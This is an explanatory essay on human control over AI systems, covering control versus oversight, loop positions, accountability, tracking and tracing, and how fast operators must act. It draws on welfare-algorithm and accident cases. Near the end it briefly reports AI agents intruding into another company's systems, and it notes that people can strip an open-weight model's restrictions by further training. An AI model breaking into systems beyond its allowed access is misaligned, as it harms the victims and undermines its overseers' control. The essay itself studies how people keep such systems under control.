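# Human control over AI systems: what it requires in practice and how it relates to transparency and accountability

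## What does it mean for humans to control an AI system?

Human control over an AI system is the practical ability of identified people to start, limit, change or stop what the system does in time to affect the outcome. International bodies have called for it in their AI principles since 2019, usually alongside transparency and accountability. It is hard to define because a person can monitor a system, approve its results and even take the blame for it without having that ability.

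Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, used a machine-learning model to give benefit applicants risk scores, and chose whom to investigate for fraud based on those scores. Amnesty International says the agency had done this since at least 2013, according to National Technology News in *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*. In 2018 an independent supervisory authority concluded that the algorithm for parental benefits did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected that conclusion, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. The agency stopped using the model only after Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation in November 2024. Sweden's data protection authority intervened from June 2025,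 and the agency took the model out of use during the authority's investigation, as Computer Weekly reported in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

Controlling this model could have meant deciding to switch it on, restricting it to one benefit, forbidding certain input data, changing the score above which a file goes to an investigator, or withdrawing the model. The supervisory authority's 2018 report was official scrutiny based on data, but it was not control, because it left the decision to carry on with an agency that disagreed with it. An investigator who cleared a wrongly flagged parent would not control the model either, because she would correct one result without changing how the model scored the next batch.

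### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition taken from research on company boards. The wording comes from Herman (1981), and Cullen and Brennan (2017) revived it after finding that some authors treated control, monitoring and oversight as the same thing. Because this defines control as a capacity, someone may still control a system that they never need to stop. Having a stop button isn't enough if the button does nothing.

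A definition of control made for boards has to be stricter when applied to software. Boards deliberate over weeks, but a model can score a whole day's claims before anyone has opened the first file, so the capacity for control has to work quickly enough to affect the outcome. It also has to belong to identified people, because a shutdown procedure doesn't provide control if nobody in particular is authorized to trigger it.

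Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by timing and by the kind of work. Control consists of operational measures taken before or while the system runs, such as programmed limits, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where software can do no outside damage), an approval step or a shutdown procedure. Oversight measures, such as audits, accident reports, appeals and liability, either come afterwards or work through policy and governance. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight helps people find them, repair them or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight always needs control as well. An alarm for anomalous outputs prevents failures only if somebody can act on it, and attacking a system in tests before launch makes it safer only if somebody fixes the weaknesses found.

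Their notion of control does not always require a person to supervise the system as it runs. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by setting its limits beforehand. This still counts as human control in the sense used above, provided that identifiable people set the limits and can revise them.

The line between control and oversight also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the system includes only the machines, the inspector is an overseer who removes bad products after they are made. She becomes part of the control if the system is the whole plant, since her work keeps bad products from leaving the building. They accept that management has to choose the boundary, and they want the choice recorded. For a benefits agency, the sensible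 boundary is the point where a decision affects the claimant, so a review that begins after her payment has stopped is oversight, even if the agency calls it control.

Many researchers instead use "human oversight" to cover both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. Intervening can mean anything from correcting one output to halting a process or retraining the system. On this definition, control is part of oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Only causal power is control in Herman's sense. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, likewise treats the power to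 intervene as part of human oversight.

The wide usage of "oversight" has some merit, since nobody can intervene sensibly in a system that nobody watches. But it also means an organisation can claim oversight when all it does is watch. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. That gap is easier to notice if "oversight" means watching and reviewing a system, with or without the power to intervene, and "control" means having that power.

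### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Older terms describe a person's position relative to a loop in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. "Human in command" usually refers to the wider decision about whether, when and for what to use the system. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group, lists all three as ways to achieve proper oversight. For example, a benefits office might use software to find payments to stop. If a payment stops only when an officer signs, the officer is in the loop. If it stops automatically unless an officer watching the queue cancels the instruction, she is on the loop. The managers who decide whether to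 use such software are in command.

In *The End of the Loop*, a study of the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the picture of a human in or on the loop suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems have grown more complex. He suggests that finding a place for ourselves in that picture mostly reassures us that humans are accountable in the end.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms but replace the picture with a causal test based on what would happen without the person. If the process could then produce no effective output, her involvement is constitutive, and she works as a gate. If the system would produce its output by default, but she could prevent, modify or override it, her involvement is corrective, and she works as a switch. The test separates two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation. At level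 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. This is one more increment of machine authority on the scale, but for Baum and Laux the person's role changes in kind, from constitutive to corrective.

The gate gives a person more control than the switch in one respect. If the person at a gate does nothing, the output does not take effect, whereas the person at a switch has to notice the problem and act in time to stop it.

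A person can be necessary to a process without having power over it. Baum and Laux imagine someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without any real judgement. She is in the loop, because the process stops without her, but every outcome is the one the software would have produced on its own. Manheim and Homewood describe such arrangements as a veneer of human oversight on an automated process, where the designers put a person there to tick a box and never built the system to take her judgement into account. Her control is also limited if she can only accept or refuse the item in front of her. Corrective intervention, as Baum and Laux define it, can go further. It can target a single output, the AI system, a colleague, the screen that colleague works from, or the way the organisation has arranged the work. For example, an official who can suspend a scoring system after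 seeing ten strange files has more control than a colleague who signs all ten.

This argument from definitions establishes that a person's position in the loop does not always match their control over the system, but not how often the two differ. Standing outside the process does not make someone an overseer either. Baum and Laux use that term only for a person whom an organisation has systematically prepared, and who can consciously monitor operations and intervene to reduce risks substantially. They concede that the job is hard because it takes sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

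Timing also matters within corrective involvement. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a person watches in real time and can step in at once, asynchronous when she reads the logs every week and adjusts the system's future behaviour, and anticipatory when she sets the bounds of permissible action before the system runs and revises them with experience. Their example is a self-driving car. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, which need her confirmation, and on the loop for rerouting around traffic, which the car does unless she overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but anyone who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance has anticipatory influence over it. Because human control can differ between decisions within the same system, a claim that a system has a human in the loop needs to specify which decision it covers.

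The two taxonomies classify the weekly log review differently. Baum and Laux count it as a form of human-on-the-loop involvement because it shapes what the system does next. Manheim and Homewood would call the review oversight and only the resulting adjustment control. Their description is more accurate for the claimant whose case was in last week's log, because nobody was in a position to stop that decision.

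### Who holds the control

One person rarely holds all the power to start, limit, change or stop an AI system. An operator, such as a caseworker or a radiologist, can reject or correct individual outputs. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides whether to use it, on which cases and with what staff. The provider, which develops and supplies the system, can redesign or retrain it. Public authorities can forbid a use or attach conditions to it.

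Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight by task into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In their medical examples, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, a system designer notices over many cases that the model's performance is drifting and retrains it, and a hospital compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. The layers do not always correspond to separate organisations, since the compliance officer and the radiologist may share an employer.

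A Dutch case shows why it matters which level of control people are discussing. The benefits agency UWV collected internet addresses, planted hidden cookies and used algorithms to flag unemployment claimants whom it suspected of being abroad. According to Euronews (2025), the system led to 3,600 investigations, and the agency adjusted benefits in 460 cases. UWV said that nobody had lost payments solely because of the algorithm. That defence applies at the operator's level, where it means that something besides the software contributed to each outcome. Whether the agency should have been tracking claimants at all was a question for the organisation, and careful review of individual files could not have settled it. The agency scrapped the system after government lawyers warned that it breached privacy law.

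A developer can also lose control of a model by making it open-weight, which means that anyone can download its numerical parameters. Manheim and Homewood note that the developer will then generally have no oversight of what other people deploy. Those people can remove the model's built-in restrictions by training it further, and any remaining control over a copy lies with whoever runs it.

### From the weapons talks to lists of principles

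Human control became a principle in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later gave the concept a theoretical basis with their tracking and tracing conditions, but the phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

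The diplomats made some progress on what control might consist of. UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three forms of control that had become widely accepted as practical limits: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which forces use it, and control through interaction between human and machine during use. The first two can be applied before the weapon is fired.

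The idea then spread to general AI principles, which place it under different headings. The sixth of the ten principles in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is "Human oversight and determination", but it is mainly about responsibility. It says that states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity, and that oversight includes public as well as individual oversight. People may choose to cede control to AI systems in limited contexts, but as a rule they should not cede life and death decisions. The principle's two paragraphs do not cover how to interrupt a running system. A separate principle, on proportionality, adds that "final human determination should apply" where effects are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

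The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has five principles, none of which has control or oversight as its heading. The current wording, from May 2024, includes "human agency and oversight" as an example of a safeguard under the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The principle on robustness, security and safety is more practical. It calls for mechanisms to ensure, as appropriate, that systems can be overridden, repaired or safely decommissioned if they risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. In its background note on the 2024 change, the OECD describes the overriding as happening "by human interaction", but the principle itself does not mention who does it, so an automatic cut-off would seem to satisfy it.

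UNESCO has a heading for human control but includes little about stopping a system, while the OECD covers stopping a system without a separate heading for control. A framework's table of contents is therefore a poor guide to whether it requires human control, and the same caution applies when looking for the principle in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

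Both organisations give transparency and accountability their own headings, although UNESCO's heading for accountability is "Responsibility and accountability". Transparency means that information about a system and its use is available to those who need it. The Swedish agency was not transparent when it refused to show Lighthouse Reports the model's code or input variables. Accountability means that an identified person or body must answer for what a system does and bear the consequences.

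## How does control differ from transparency and accountability?

Control is about who can change what an AI system does, transparency is about who can know what it does, and accountability is about who must answer for it. These principles can look like one in a small firm, where the same person may be able to do all three. They are easier to tell apart when one is present and another is missing.

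### Having one without the others

A benefits office might publish everything about a model that stops payments, including its code, its error rates and the reason for each decision. Suppose the model runs at midnight and the bank acts on its instructions within minutes, but the staff arrive at eight. A claimant can find out why her payment stopped, but nobody could have intervened in time. More disclosure would not change that. The office would need a delay before the bank acts and someone on duty with the authority to cancel.

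*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated car that alerts its driver to danger at the last second, leaving her little chance to steer to safety however well she understands the car. Some systems also need to act fast to be useful. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) gives the example of ship defences against missiles or swarms of drones, where a person may be unable to control individual decisions at all. People can then control only whether to deploy the system and within what limits.

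Conversely, an opaque system can have a reliable off switch. Secrecy about the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's fraud model kept outsiders from knowing how it worked, but the agency could still withdraw it. An operator can also switch off a neural network whose outputs nobody can explain, provided that the switch works and the service can continue without the network. But switching it off is a crude form of control. To restrict the network to the cases it handles well, the operator has to know where it fails.

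People may also have to answer for outcomes they had little power to change. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology rather than the operator.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Elish reports that the software misclassified the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Days after the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. She had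 some control, since she was looking down shortly before the impact and might have braked if she had been watching the road. But other people had decided to run the car without the Volvo's safety features and to rely on a human to take over with little warning, which people do badly.

Elish applies her term to operators with limited control, and in her main cases the operators had some control over what happened. The driver whose car alerts her at the last second would be the extreme case if the police then charged her with causing the crash. The evidence is a few famous accidents and their news coverage, mostly American, so it shows that misplaced blame occurs but not how often. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer. The publicity came nearly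 two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians had no way to see that the machine was malfunctioning. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes news at once and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

Someone can also have full control of an AI system and answer to nobody. A person who downloads an open-weight model, removes its restrictions and runs it anonymously on their own computer can start, limit, change or stop it at will. If it harms somebody, neither the victim nor a regulator knows whom to pursue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make the related point in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that control does not guarantee good conduct. They imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but uses it in an unlawful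 attack anyway to gain an advantage. On their theory, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. But she can be culpable without being accountable to anyone, for example if her government shields her from prosecution.

### What the principles need from each other

Control depends on information that reaches the controller in time. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Elish recounts, the plant's automatic system received readings of the cooling water level in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct indicator of that level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse.

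The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced a similar problem in 2009, before their airliner crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it to recover from a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

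Both crews had the power to intervene, but their instruments gave them misleading information. Publishing the designs of the reactor and the airliner would not have helped, because public documents describe how a system works in general. A controller needs to know the system's current state, in a form she can use in the minutes available. In other respects she may need less than full transparency. Davidovic notes that some users concerned mainly with safety need to know only when not to trust the system, while others need to know about its training data to anticipate failures in a new setting. Experiments can test whether on-screen explanations make people better at intervening.

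Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the word "loop" causes some of the confusion between information and control. A friend who keeps you in the loop gives you news that you aren't normally expected to act on. In an engineer's control loop, readings come in from the machine and commands go back to it. An organisation can therefore advertise a "human in the loop" who only receives reports. Wilson and colleagues compare such claims to greenwashing, but their argument is about language, and they have not yet studied what the humans described this way do at work.

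Accountability depends on evidence of who could have acted and did not. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains why a log of an AI system's actions may not contain this evidence. A bare log records that an action took place, when it took place, and whether the system had permission. It does not record whether anyone had the authority and enough time to override the action, so nobody can tell from it whether a human could have intervened.

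Suppose a log shows that a model stopped a claimant's payment at 14:02, with permission. An officer may have had ten minutes and a working cancel button and ignored both, or her login may have expired that morning, leaving her unable to cancel. The log is identical in both cases, so no way of reading it can show whether she was negligent or unable to act. In Janssen's formal version, a record E answers a yes-or-no question D only if some procedure f gives the true answer, f(E), in every case the question covers. If two cases share the same E but have different true answers, no such f exists.

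The record therefore has to label events with the relevant legal category, such as "protected data" or "external recipient". It also has to show the relations between events that settle the legal question, such as who held which authority at that moment or where a piece of information came from. Janssen gives the example of two AI agents in one company. One reads confidential files about a deal, and the other sends a message to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted, but a log of them cannot show whether the message contained anything from the files. A tamper-evident log has the same weakness, since it proves only that nobody altered it afterwards.

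This argument is close to true by definition, because Janssen stipulates what the bare log leaves out. Its practical importance depends on how many organisations keep such logs, which he has not measured. He has planned an experiment in which three expert panels judge the same cases. One panel would get a bare log, another would also see where information came from, and the third would get a record with both the relations and the legal labels. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the full record, his criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 version of his report contains no results. He accepts that a record can meet the criterion and still be incomplete or dishonest.

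Investigators also need records from before the moment of failure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log all relevant human decisions about design, use and policy, so that anyone investigating an outcome can readily identify the decisions that led to it. After the Uber crash, television channels replayed footage of the safety driver glancing down, but a decision to switch off automatic braking leaves no such footage. Investigators can attribute that decision to someone only if that person's part in it is on record.

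Accountability in turn gives people a reason to use the control they have. The Swedish agency could have withdrawn its model at any time, but it did so only under outside pressure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who rely on computers to make decisions can feel less responsible for the consequences. They conclude that a strict legal duty may not be enough if commanders do not regard a weapon's actions as their own.

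Accountability can be misdirected. If operators are reliably blamed, the managers and engineers who could redesign the system have less reason to do so. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, a critic of human oversight requirements, who warns that these requirements let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule that would guard against this: a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. For example, a manager may have the final say over hiring but only sign off the software's recommendations. Because she has never assessed the candidates, she lacks the ability to use her authority well. Under this rule, her employer must give her the time and information to assess them herself before holding her responsible for the outcome.

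### Tracking and tracing

 

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that the call for "meaningful" human control demands more than an operator's presence, because operators often lack information and time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven responded by building responsibility into the definition of control. They started from a theory of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998 to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. The theory requires that the process leading a person to act respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger and still be unable to leave the house, so the process does not respond to reasons as it should. A victim of brainwashing acts for reasons, but they are somebody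 else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from individuals to combinations of people and machines.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. For example, an image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore concerns what the system would do if the facts or people's reasons were different, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The reasons need not be the operator's. An automated car can track the reasons of legislators by obeying a speed limit that its passenger would like to ignore.

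Kozlovski (2025) objects in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. Two job applicants, for example, may have such different strengths that neither is the better choice overall. A hiring system could weigh every relevant reason and still have to pick one applicant, and it is unclear what tracking would then require.

Tracking is also different from the power to intervene. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic engineering theories treat control as a causal, operational relation between a controller and a system, whereas tracking concerns how closely the system's behaviour follows the controller's reasons. A system could do what its designers and users want in every situation even if nobody could stop it, and an operator may have a working stop button for a system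 that doesn't track human reasons at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can be in control without acting close to the event, so a weapon might be under human control even if no operator approves each attack. The tracking condition is therefore little help in finding out whether, for example, a benefits office can halt its model at short notice.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of an accident, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance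 system. If he could have checked the system beforehand but did not, and then finds himself locked into it, his responsibility traces back to the missing check. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers or to others who built and maintained the aircraft.

Tracing connects control to responsibility because it requires one person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The organisation as a whole has the necessary understanding, but no individual has all of it. This is a responsibility gap, in which several people might seem responsible for a harm but none meets the usual conditions of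 knowledge and control. Kozlovski notes that philosophers disagree about whether such gaps are possible.

An organisation cannot satisfy tracing just by naming somebody. Kozlovski argues that in the Uber case, arbitrarily designating the safety driver or a software engineer would not be enough. The responsible person needs relevant training and a system that makes it technically feasible to act on that responsibility. If she has neither, the organisation has created a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise insist that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame after one.

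Responsibility can also be only partly missing. Kozlovski discusses an imaginary human resources executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant because an accredited hiring system, biased against Black women, recommended doing so. Whether Herbert can explain the decision is a separate question from whether he deserves blame. A complaints panel can demand an explanation from him because the decision was his, but if the system is opaque, he may be unable to give the true one. Accountability then fails for lack of transparency, even though Herbert was free to overrule the system.

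### Is control only a means to accountability?

Many writers on meaningful human control value it mainly as a way to keep people responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues present it as a response to responsibility gaps, and Liu and Xu hold that control is meaningful only if it lets people assign responsibility to someone. From this, one could easily conclude that control has no value of its own and would be unnecessary if someone answered for every harm.

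Two benefits offices might each have a model that wrongly orders a thousand payments stopped. At the first office, an official notices and cancels the orders before the bank acts. At the second, the payments stop and people miss their rent. Six months later, the office identifies the manager at fault, dismisses him and compensates everyone. The claimants would still rather have been with the first office, even though the second office's accountability was faultless. The difference is greater when the harm is irreversible, since no verdict on the Uber crash could undo the pedestrian's death.

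Accountability can also prevent harm in advance, because the prospect of punishment makes people careful, but this works only on people who can act differently. When an office's model runs at midnight, the threat of a fine protects claimants only if it leads the office to add some form of control, such as a delay or a cancel button. Accountability then prevents harm through control, so control cannot be merely a means to accountability.

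Davidovic lists five purposes that human control can serve, one of which is responsibility and accountability. The others are safety and precision, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. Different purposes may require placing people in different positions. Evidence about what works should decide where to place the human if the purpose is safety, but if it is responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment may be enough as long as it is clear. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, the owner could count as being in control for legal purposes. An agency that cared only about accountability might therefore choose a signatory who is easy to identify but badly placed to catch errors.

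Two of Davidovic's distinctions complicate the comparison. She says accountability sometimes requires only an explanation of why a decision was A rather than B, which software can supply. This is closer to what people usually mean by transparency. Her category of institutional stability also includes cases where only the appearance of control matters, such as a backup driver who reassures pedestrians without making the car any safer. The driver's presence is not evidence that anyone controls the car, and Davidovic leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason to have a backup driver.

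Control serves accountability in some arrangements. When a machine acts too fast for human review, an organisation may still want a named person to authorise its deployment so that somebody will answer for the results. But the people a system can hurt also need someone who can stop it, regardless of who is held accountable later.

### The three principles compared

| | Human control | Transparency | Accountability |
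|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | Who can change what the system does? | Who can know what the system does? | Who must answer for what the system does? |
| **Holder** | Identified people with the authority and the means to act, such as an operator or a manager at the deployer | People who need the information, such as overseers, claimants, auditors and the public | An identified person or body with a duty to answer and bear the consequences |
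| **Timing** | Before or during operation, early enough to affect the outcome | Live for an overseer; before or after use for most other readers | Duty assigned in advance, answers mostly due after the event |
| **Evidence** | Proof that a named person had authority, a working means of intervention and enough time | Information that its intended readers can obtain, understand and use | Records that link outcomes to human decisions and show who could have acted |
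| **Typical failure** | A person watches or approves but cannot change the outcome | Information reaches the wrong people or arrives too late | Blame lands on the nearest operator, or on nobody |

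## What must be in place before a person can control a running system?

To stop a faulty AI system in time, an operator has to detect the fault, understand it, decide on a response and intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a disaster for civilisation, sets out this sequence. Each step depends on preparations made before the system starts. An operator can't detect a departure from limits that nobody has set, and her decision has little effect while she waits for a manager to approve it.

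### Limits and signals

Control starts with a definition of what the system may do. Car makers use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system should work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers of AI systems to define what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, an employer can forbid hiring software from scoring candidates' facial expressions, even if the software is able to do so.

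A benefits office might let its model flag files but not stop payments, restrict it to housing benefit, and cap it at 200 flagged files a day. Other industries have long built such limits into their machines. Manheim and Homewood mention autopilots with fixed ranges of altitude and speed, infusion pumps with set drug doses, and industrial robots that work inside safety cages. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add geofencing, which keeps a vehicle within a set area, and envelope protection, which blocks any command that would take an aircraft outside its safe range.

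Limits fail when their designers overlook a case. Manheim and Homewood point out that programmed limits can replace human supervision only if the designers have formally described every relevant scenario. Engineers can do this for a fuel pump, but a benefits office can't list every unusual circumstance a claimant might be in. Moral limits are even harder to specify, because people disagree about them and can't easily express them as numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect moral limits to remain imprecise, and want people rather than software to decide when to depart from them.

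The operator then needs signals that the system is operating outside its limits. Gaube and colleagues list some useful ones, such as an unusual pattern of outputs, outputs that break a rule of the field, a mismatch with an outside benchmark, or conditions unlike those in the training data. The benefits office could track how many files the model flags each day and how many of those flags investigators later reject. Signals fail when they are hidden, late, scattered across several computer systems, or so numerous that staff stop paying attention to them.

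Some faults show up only across many files. A reviewer who reads forty files a day can't see that the model flags single mothers twice as often as other claimants, so someone has to compare the rates. A system's effects can also hide its errors, and Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing as an example. If the police patrol wherever a model predicts crime, they record more crime there, and the records seem to confirm the prediction. A benefits agency that investigates only flagged files has a similar problem, because it never learns about fraud in the others. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged files would help the agency estimate how much fraud the model misses.

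### Understanding and authority

Suppose the number of flags jumps from 150 to 400 in a day. The model may have broken, someone may have changed the application form, or fraud may have surged. To tell these apart and respond, the operator has to know the normal range, what has changed recently and which response suits each cause.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say an overseer needs to know only enough about the model to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. They suggest training overseers on examples of the system's errors, which can help them recognise errors later. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards for what counts as problematic behaviour, and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out.

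The system's output can distort the operator's understanding. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant, for example, is more likely to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the output only after they have formed their own view of the case. Sometimes nobody has the necessary understanding. Manheim and Homewood argue that a person can't meaningfully supervise a language model in real time as it changes the code of a complex program, because even the program's developers often can't foresee what a change will do. Automated tests can catch some of the errors these changes introduce.

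The operator also needs authority to act on what she has understood without asking permission. This requires a written instruction that names her and her deputy, lists the actions they may take and specifies what evidence is sufficient. Their computer accounts must allow the same actions. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice rather than just the installation of a button. He asks what people can interrupt, who may do so, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. The last question would matter at the benefits office if managers ignored claimants' complaints until a statistician had confirmed them.

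Perez used language models from two laboratories to classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring was mostly authority, meaning that someone could intervene in practice but had no clear right to. With vehicles, robots and systems that act autonomously, it was mostly the technical means to intervene.

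These results depend on judgements made by language models. The database may also omit cases in which someone stopped a system before it hurt anyone, so the 80% is not a general failure rate for human control. Still, the results suggest that before buying new software, an agency with a risk-scoring model should check its rules about who may intervene.

A person with formal authority to override a system may still be discouraged from using it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if she doubts she can justify rejecting it. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

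Authority to stop a system can also be shared so widely that no one is responsible for using it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, but riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

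### Time to act

Manheim and Homewood describe a speed mismatch in which harm arrives before people can understand the problem and react. If reaction is split into its steps, an organisation can check for this with an inequality:

**time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time for the action to take effect < time to harm**

Both periods start when the system goes wrong. The invented figures below compare a benefits model, whose orders to stop payments reach the bank after four days, with a payment system whose transfers become irreversible after five seconds.

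| | Benefits model | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 24 hours (daily report) | 1 second (automatic alert) |
| Understand | 6 hours | 20 seconds |
| Decide | 2 hours | 5 seconds |
| Take effect | 4 hours | 1 second |
| **Total** | **36 hours** | **27 seconds** |
| **Time to harm** | **96 hours** | **5 seconds** |

The benefits office has 60 hours to spare. If it replaced the daily report with a weekly one to save money, detection could take 168 hours, raising the total to 180. The office would then lose control of the model for most of the week, even though its staff, their authority and the cancel button had not changed.

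The payment system fails the test by 22 seconds. If it sends 40 faulty transfers a second, 880 of them will be irreversible by the time the operator's stop takes effect. Making the alert and the stop instant would save only two seconds, because most of the delay comes from the operator reading and thinking. Training might make her faster, but not fast enough to do both in under five seconds.

People can control such a system only through limits set in advance. One option is an automatic cap. After 100 transfers that break the usual pattern, the software holds the rest until a person releases them, so up to 100 faulty transfers would go through instead of 880. Another option is to keep every transfer reversible for 60 seconds, which gives the operator time for her 27-second response. The cap will sometimes hold up legitimate transfers and the delay slows every customer, so someone has to weigh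 these drawbacks beforehand.

Railways have the same problem. Perez notes that the physics of braking determines how long a train takes to stop, and no rule can shorten that time. Regulators can instead limit the train's speed and set a minimum distance between trains, so that trains can stop in time.

Adding up the four times gives a cautious estimate, because the steps can overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can intervene before they have a complete explanation. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents four days later. A rule to pause first and investigate afterwards works well if pausing is safe and causes little disruption. An organisation should base the estimate on its slowest shift, since an expert who answers in two minutes at noon may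 take an hour at three in the morning.

### How many decisions can people review?

A person may have enough time to review any one decision but not all of them. In another invented example, a system makes 600 decisions an hour and three reviewers spend two minutes on each one they check. Together they can check 90 an hour, or 15%, and the other 510 take effect without review. To review everything at the same pace, the organisation would need 20 reviewers. If the three had to review everything themselves, they would have 18 seconds per decision. Breaks and time spent correcting errors would leave even less time for review.

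Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for when nothing better exists, which is coverage × detection × remediation. Coverage here is 15%. Suppose the reviewers notice 80% of the errors in the files they check, and the office corrects 90% of those. These percentages are also invented, and real reviewers may do much worse. Since 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.108, the office corrects about 11 of every 100 errors. Even perfect reviewers could not raise this above 15, because they never see the files containing the other 85.

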